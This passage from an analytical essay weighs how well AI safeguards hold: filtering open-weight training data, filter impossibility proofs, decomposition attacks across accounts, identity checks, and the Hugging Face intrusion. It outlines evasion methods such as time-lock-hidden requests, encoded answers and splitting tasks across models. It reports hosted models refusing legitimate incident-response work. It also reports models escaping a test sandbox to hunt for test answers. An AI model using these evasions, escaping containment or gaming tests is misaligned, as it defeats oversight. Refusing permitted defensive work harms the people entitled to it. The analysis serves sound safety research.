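Filtering has a less certain record in commercial models. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found it ineffective in gpt-oss. They suspect that the results depend heavily on the details of the filter, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so the cases are hard to compare. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, which don't require special knowledge.

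### Putting the knowledge back

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is little work for someone who knows how to do it. The longest attacks in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments took about 17 hours on two processors. Casper and colleagues note that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Good training material may be harder to get. The collection that O'Brien and colleagues used was part of a project that had cost more than $200,000, and it contained only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Unlike someone recording a film from a screen, who has the whole film in front of them, someone restoring a missing ability has to find the knowledge outside the model, and if they already have it, they may not need the model's help.

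Only one group has to retrain the model, because it can publish the result for everyone else. Filtering therefore makes the first dangerous copy harder to produce but doesn't prevent others from copying it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes preparing a model before release so that later training can't give it a chosen ability. This safeguard still has to withstand an attacker who has the model's parameters.

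A user can also give the model a document instead of training it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had the abstract of the right scientific paper. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

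How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the document. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the answer, a person could use the tool directly, so the model offers little extra help. This argument is convincing when the answer is a single fact in an abstract, but less so when a project requires someone to find, compare and apply many papers. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether this holds for large models.

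### Abilities that a useful model needs

A filter also removes knowledge that people want. The models that Rathi and Radford trained became slightly worse at biology, and they answered health questions with nonsense, such as that bone cysts were a type of bacteria. Medicine was only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and a real filter would target a much narrower subject. But virologists need some of the same facts that a bioterrorist would, and if anyone can download the model, its developer can't give those facts only to virologists.

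The problem is worse in cybersecurity, where the same ability is often both useful and harmful. Programmers have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and attackers have to find it before they can exploit it. Casper and colleagues list hacking and defence among the closely linked abilities that filtering may be unable to separate. A developer could remove texts about breaking into computers, but a good programming model would still be able to read code, notice mistakes and test their effects.

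Models can also pick up abilities from traces of text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents that contained occasional bits of French, and researchers could still get some basic French out of it. A general ability to reason is even harder to leave out, because it doesn't come from any one set of documents. Most customers also want the model for that ability, so the developer has to deliver it, and the first premise of the argument against copy protection holds again.

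In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, but failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Even if GLM-5.3 had stronger refusals, they would mainly have hindered people unwilling to modify the model or download a modified one. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. According to Axios, Hugging Face used its predecessor, GLM-5.2, to investigate a breach after American models had refused to help.

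A developer can still control when to release a model, and to whom. Anthropic at first gave its hacking-capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic was describing GLM-5.3 as a model with similarly strong abilities that anyone could use. In *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI, Hadley (2026) stresses that nobody can recall an open-weight model after publication, so its developer needs to know beforehand what it can do without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing this before release by deliberately fine-tuning the model for harm.

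## Whether a hosted AI model can help some users and refuse others

The provider of a hosted model can refuse some requests and still earn money from the others, and a user who records a refusal doesn't get the withheld answer. A film studio could protect a film completely by never showing it to anyone, but it would then earn nothing from the film. Because the hosted model stays on the provider's computers, users can't train it to stop refusing, as they can with a downloaded model.

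The first premise of the argument against copy protection is that DRM has to deliver what it protects. A safeguard, meaning any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, can keep the model from producing that help at all, so the premise is false for some answers. But when a legitimate customer needs the same answer that an attacker wants, the model has to produce it, and the premise holds.

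### Who needs the answer

For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), a study of how AI models handle cybersecurity questions, researchers selected 300 candidate requests. Three security experts reviewed them and kept 150, divided equally among three kinds. The examples in this table are invented:

| Kind of request | What it covers | Example | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Clear defensive, educational, administrative or authorised purposes | How should a school store its pupils' passwords? | Ordinary users |
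| Ambiguous | Dual-use abilities, or missing information about permission or the target | Does this program have a security flaw? | Programmers and attackers |
| High-risk | Abilities that could directly enable a break-in, theft or disruption | Break into this hospital's network | Almost only attackers |

The researchers chose to include equal numbers of each kind of request, so those numbers don't show how common each kind is. Real requests are probably also harder to sort, because the researchers kept only requests on which all three experts agreed.

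A provider can refuse the request about the hospital no matter who makes it and lose hardly any legitimate business. One exception may be security specialists, whom hospitals sometimes hire to test their networks by attacking them, and who could make the same request for legitimate work.

Refusing the question about the program does much more harm, because programmers and attackers both need to know where the flaw is. The provider can't write an answer that only the programmer can use, any more than a studio can show a picture that people can see but cameras can't record. Anthropic acknowledged this when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, writing that queries useful to security professionals and biologists could be dangerous if malicious users could make them too.

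A studio that uses DRM still has to show the film to every paying customer, any of whom might copy it. With dual-use help, however, the programmer and the attacker are usually different people, so the provider can try to help one and refuse the other.

### What a perfect filter would change

Another common argument that safeguards must fail is that no filter can recognise every harmful question to a model or every harmful answer from it.

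A perfect filter, one that always correctly identified what was being requested and what the answer would contain, would block every attempt to disguise the request about the hospital. It still couldn't determine whether to answer the question about the program if the programmer and the attacker sent exactly the same text. If no harmful help had any legitimate use, the provider would never have to deliver it, but an imperfect filter might still let some through by mistake.

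Better filters can therefore reduce mistakes, but they don't solve the problem of dual-use help. The three best-known mathematical results about safeguards are mainly about filters, and each proves less than its title or publicity suggests.

#### Answers in disguise

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gave two proofs. The first uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, which shows that no general method can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being harmful. Language models read and write programs, so no filter can correctly judge every program a model might read or write.

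The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that blocks every program it can't show to be safe. Such a filter would block all harmful programs, but also many harmless ones.

Their second proof covers answers of limited length. In it, a user can have the model rewrite its answer in any reversible code, and the filter sees only the rewritten answer. Any harmless-looking sentence might then be a harmful one in code. If the filter has to block a harmful answer in every code the user might know, it must block every sentence or none.

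This requires a model that carries out any such rewriting accurately, and a filter that checks only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the result doesn't cover filters that examine the question and the answer together. The provider of a hosted model can see both, and can also train the model to refuse suspicious rewriting.

#### Filters weaker than the model

Running a second large model on every request is expensive, so providers usually want a filter that is smaller and faster than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines the consequences of this difference in computing power.

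Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until the reader has done a set amount of calculation. In the best-known kind, the reader starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. With r = 2, n = 55 and t = 10, the remainders are 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16, so the solution is 16.

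The puzzle's maker knows that 55 = 5 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The maker can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, which is 24, and 2²⁴ also leaves a remainder of 16 after division by 55. With very large primes and a large t, the maker finishes quickly, while everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

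A model with enough time to do all the squarings can read a request hidden in this way, but a filter without enough time can't distinguish the request from random data. Ball and colleagues proved that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a matching source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell apart from the harmless ones. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, as many cryptographers believe.

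The model that Ball and colleagues constructed for their theorem looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and follows the instructions inside, and they concede that this behaviour may be contrived. The theorem shows that no way of building fast filters works for every possible model, but it doesn't establish that every commercial model has such a hole. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) drew that broader conclusion.

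The magazine also described a practical test in which Jaiden Fairoze and collaborators exploited the same difference in power to get forbidden answers from several commercial models. At least some products therefore have this weakness. A provider can reduce it by paying for a stronger filter or by training the model itself to refuse once it has understood the request. Ball and colleagues' conclusion concerns filters without access to the model's internal workings, but a company that runs its own model has that access.

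A similar result has been proved for filters that check answers, including filters more powerful than the model. The proof uses a model built to hide harmful content so well that no efficient filter can distinguish its answers from safe ones. But an ordinary user couldn't find the content either without knowing the secret used to hide it. The result is therefore more relevant to a plan that causes harm without anyone noticing the danger than to a user who wants instructions they can read.

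#### A proof based on Gödel

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST extended Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI safeguards. The journal IEEE Security & Privacy published the paper in May 2026. According to NIST, the proof shows that there will always be some prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules.

The proof considers statements of the form "every program that prints prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose a reliable checker could prove it for one of them. A short program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found a prompt with such a proof, and print that prompt. The program has to contain the number n, but writing n takes only about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits if n is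 a million. For large n, the program is therefore much shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that the checker proved only longer programs can print. This is a contradiction, so for large n the checker can't prove the statement for any forbidden prompt.

The theorem doesn't justify Vassilev's inference that some harmful prompts will evade any set of rules. The statement the checker can't prove is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, but a filter only has to decide whether to block the prompt. For example, a rule that blocks every prompt containing a certain word works correctly on infinitely many prompts without anyone knowing the shortest program that prints any of them.

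Vassilev also gives a version for prompts of limited length, the only kind real models accept. In principle, a finite table could list the right decision for each of these prompts, but it would be far too large to build. The better reason to expect gaps is that people can phrase a request in an enormous number of ways, and researchers keep finding phrasings that existing safeguards miss.

### Harm assembled from harmless answers

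Even a filter that judged every answer correctly might let someone combine several permitted answers into something harmful. Glukhov and colleagues described this possibility in 2023, adding that the user has to know which parts to ask for and how to put them together. For instance, someone could use a model that will print any letter of the alphabet to spell out a dangerous document, but only if they already knew what the document said.

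A second AI model can supply some of that knowledge. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired strong models that refused harmful requests with weaker ones that mostly didn't. The strong model did the difficult but harmless part of a task and left the easy but harmful part to the weak one. In one test, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never produced one alone and Llama 2 70B did at most 3 percent of the time, but together they succeeded in 43 percent of attempts.

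The benefit varied a good deal. Another weak model, Mixtral, succeeded 25 percent of the time alone and 31 percent with Claude 3 Opus. The models are now old, and the programs were graded by GPT-4 rather than by human experts. Still, the experiment supports Jones and colleagues' main point that "even a perfectly aligned frontier model can enable harms". Each program Claude wrote was ordinary and secure, so none of its individual answers was a mistake.

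#### When one person has several accounts

A provider could respond by looking at all of a user's requests together and withholding the last piece if the user has already received the others. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied what happens when one person can use several accounts that the provider cannot link.

Suppose three accounts each ask for a different piece of code, and the pieces together would make a harmful program. The accounts may belong to three programmers with unrelated projects, or to one attacker who will combine the pieces on another computer. The provider can't see what happens to the answers after delivery. If its records look the same in both cases, any rule based on those records will treat the requests the same way.

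Blocking the attacker then means blocking harmless users as well. Suppose one attack request arrives among ten harmless requests for the same piece, and nothing distinguishes them. To have a 50 percent chance of stopping the attack, the provider must block five of the ten harmless requests on average. To be certain, it must block all ten. Sun and colleagues proved that the lowest success rate to which a provider can hold an attacker who makes one attempt is

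1 − B/D,

where B is the number of harmless requests that the provider is willing to block and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack.

A test of this used 91 harmful programming tasks, which required 365 pieces, and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. Stopping every attack would mean blocking 1,998 of the harmless requests (D), or 17.5 percent. If the provider was willing to block only 1 percent, or about 114, the formula gives the attacker a success rate of 94 percent. These figures assume an ideal provider that knows exactly which piece each request would supply.

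A provider can do much better if harmless users have established accounts and the attacker has to use new ones. It can then refuse sensitive pieces to newcomers without inconveniencing many regular users. But that advantage disappears if the attacker can keep trying and learn from each refusal. In one experiment, an attacker that learned from the provider's decisions succeeded 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 47.2 percent for one that didn't adapt. Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, and none stopped the attacks while blocking at most 1 percent of the harmless requests for the same pieces and at most 0.5 percent of unrelated requests.

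These results rely on assumptions that are generous to the attacker, including a supply of new identities that the provider can't link. Harmless pieces also don't always combine into a working harmful program. Sun and colleagues started their main selection with 491 tasks, and for 229 of them the pieces or the assembled program didn't work.

In other experiments, the danger depended on the model. *Magnet* (2026) reports that spreading a task over separate sessions reduced refusals overall but didn't meaningfully raise the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4 in the two scenarios tested. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) reports that such attacks can work in experiments but doesn't establish how common they are in practice, which would require private usage logs to measure.

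Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs more than a better reading of the requests. They suggest linking identities reliably, making new ones hard to create, or controlling how people use the answers. A provider can do something about the first two, but it has much less control over how people use an answer once it is on their computer.

### What a provider can see and change

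The provider of a hosted model has several advantages over a film studio. It sees each request before answering, can change its safeguards quickly, and can close an account. It can't take back an answer that a user has saved, but it can affect later answers.

A provider can also give a weaker answer instead of none. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that look for possible misuse. If they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Streaming services do something similar when they send a low-resolution picture to a device they don't trust. Legitimate users might get all the help they need from the weaker model, while attackers lose the abilities that only the stronger one has.

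Anthropic said that fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average triggered a switch. That figure includes both correct and mistaken switches, and the rate varies widely between users. A novelist might never notice the classifiers, but at first they diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported an update that cut biology-related switches by about 85 percent in its tests, so that people could again ask about things like their lab results. An overly strict lock on DVD players that had already been sold could not have been corrected so quickly.

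Anthropic's tests also suggest that the classifiers are hard to get past. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a model to give help that its safeguards should refuse. Fable 5 complied with none of them. Anthropic also offered outsiders rewards for finding weaknesses, and in more than 1,000 hours of testing they found no universal jailbreak, a single method that works on almost any request.

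However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in brief testing. In June, the US government used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, after receiving reports of a jailbreak of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, according to Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Fortune). Anthropic suspended access and later restored it.

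Anthropic had already written that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. Its stated aim was to make jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them on a large scale. Vassilev similarly advises providers to keep searching for weaknesses, update their safeguards and prepare to recover from successful attacks, until finding a new weakness takes more resources than attackers have. This advice is sound even if the Gödel argument doesn't prove that every safeguard has a weakness.

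Detecting misuse that develops over many requests also requires keeping records of those requests. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to find such attacks. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* points out that storing and searching these histories raises problems of privacy and consent. Keeping records to catch misuse therefore also reduces honest customers' privacy.

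Evidence is mixed on whether filters can separate legitimate biology from dangerous biology. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, compared six configurations of biology assistants. Two met the study's main standard for intervening selectively, but because of how their Claude Opus model behaved, not because of the safeguards added around it. In a further test on 104 new matched pairs of requests, the safeguards still intervened selectively but affected more than 20 percent of the harmless requests, which exceeded the study's limit. The study measured how the safeguards affect requests, and Mahato adds that the evidence doesn't demonstrate any reduction in biological risk.

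### Checking who is asking

If a request doesn't reveal its purpose, a provider can look for evidence about the user. The provider might ask for proof of identity, confirmation from an employer, or permission from the owner of the system the user wants to test.

AI companies have begun to offer some users cybersecurity tools that they refuse to others. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave only about 40 organisations access. OpenAI chose a broader approach, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme has several levels, with more powerful tools for users who pass stricter checks. The highest level gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced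 a limited preview of that model's successor.

Anthropic has since offered the same model with two different sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September release says that Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that only vetted partners in fields like cybersecurity and the life sciences could use the other version, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had planned a similar arrangement for biology in June, in which a small number of researchers would get Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards.

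#### A million applicants

To see what an identity check can achieve, suppose a million people want a certain kind of dual-use help and 100 of them are malicious. The provider's check passes 99 percent of the legitimate users and 1 percent of the malicious ones.

| Policy | Malicious users served | Legitimate users turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | 100 | 0 |
| Check identities | 1 on average | 9,999 |
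| Help no one | 0 | 999,900 |

The check rejects 99 percent of attackers and admits 99 percent of legitimate users. But attackers are so rare that it rejects about 101 legitimate users for every attacker it rejects. Someone who fails the check is almost certainly innocent, so the provider needs a way for people to appeal.

Whether checking identities is worthwhile depends on how much harm an attacker does. Let H be the harm done by each malicious user served, and c the harm done by turning away one legitimate user. The total harm is 100H if the provider helps everyone, H + 9,999c if it checks identities, and 999,900c if it helps no one. Checking is the best of the three policies if H is between about 101 and 990,000 times c, so a provider can be very unsure of H and still have good reason to check.

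The calculation assumes that each attacker applies only once. If each could apply ten times under new names, with an independent 1 percent chance of success each time, about ten of the 100 would get through. With 69 attempts each, half would. This is why Sun and colleagues want new identities to be expensive. Some customers do keep using new accounts after a ban, as when resellers replaced banned Claude accounts for companies copying the model.

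An attacker might also steal a verified user's account, or a verified user might misuse the help. An identity check can't prevent either, but it lets the provider know whose account to close and, if necessary, whom to report to the police.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, safeguards blocked a legitimate user during an emergency. The model-sharing company Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of its systems. The agent's activity had left more than 17,000 recorded events, and Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help work out what the agent had done.

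Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's staff first tried to analyze the incident with leading hosted models. This required submitting large quantities of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days, and didn't have to send the stolen passwords and other sensitive data to an outside company.

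Hugging Face did not name the hosted models at first. In a later report, it identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and said they had "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, also in Fortune). By then, OpenAI had disclosed that the attacker was a combination of its own models. They had escaped from a restricted test environment and were searching Hugging Face's data for answers to the test. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July.

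Safeguards aimed at customers could not have prevented this attack, because no customer had asked for it, but they did hinder the response. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, argued that it made no sense to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would not refuse. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune that defenders needed tools that would not refuse to examine malicious code, and accounts that would not be flagged, in the middle of an attack. The problem he described was real, though he has an interest in this conclusion because his company's business depends on open models.

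Hugging Face drew a more modest lesson. It advised defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before they need it, and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A restricted-access programme might also have solved the problem if it had covered this kind of work and Hugging Face had enrolled beforehand, since an identity check that takes a week is of little use during an attack.

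The case also shows that a refusal withholds an ability only if people can't get it elsewhere. Anyone with suitable computers, including attackers, could run GLM-5.2, so the hosted models' refusals made the work less convenient for Hugging Face without putting this level of help out of anyone's reach. Safeguards matter more for abilities that only hosted models have, but open-weight models are only months behind, so those abilities may not stay exclusive for long.

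### One answer or continued help

The identity check in the example let through an average of one attacker in 100. Whether that is a success depends on what the attacker needs from the model.

If the dangerous help is a set of instructions that anyone can reuse and share, the provider faces the studio's problem with a leaked film. By the formula for leaks, the chance that at least one of the 100 attackers passes the check is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. The check cuts the number of attackers served by 99 percent, but it lowers the chance that the instructions get out only from near certainty to 63 percent. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, the check could pass only one malicious applicant in 10,000. Closing the attacker's account afterwards wouldn't help, because the attacker would already have the instructions.

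Now suppose each attacker needs the model's help every day for 30 days, to examine a particular network and work out what to do when a step fails. If the provider has a 10 percent chance each day of noticing the misuse and closing the account, an attacker has a 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, chance of finishing. Together with the identity check, this reduces the expected number of attackers who finish from 100 to about 0.04, as long as they can't continue under another name. A record of one attacker's sessions may also be of little use to another attacker with a different target.

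The safeguards are the same in both examples, but they work far better in the second. Providers therefore have the strongest reason to refuse everyone when a single answer would do serious, lasting harm, even if some researchers have a legitimate use for it. They can be more generous with help that is dangerous only in quantity or over a long period, since they have time to notice a mistake.

Many real tasks fall between these extremes. Someone who obtains a dangerous laboratory procedure may still need advice when it doesn't work, so later refusals can matter even after the first answer has leaked. In cybersecurity, an attacker who receives continued help may end up with a finished program that others can use without help, but it works only until the owners of the targeted systems fix the flaw it exploits. A provider that gives defenders a powerful model some months before everyone else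 lets them find and fix flaws first, so an exploit that leaks afterwards will do less damage.
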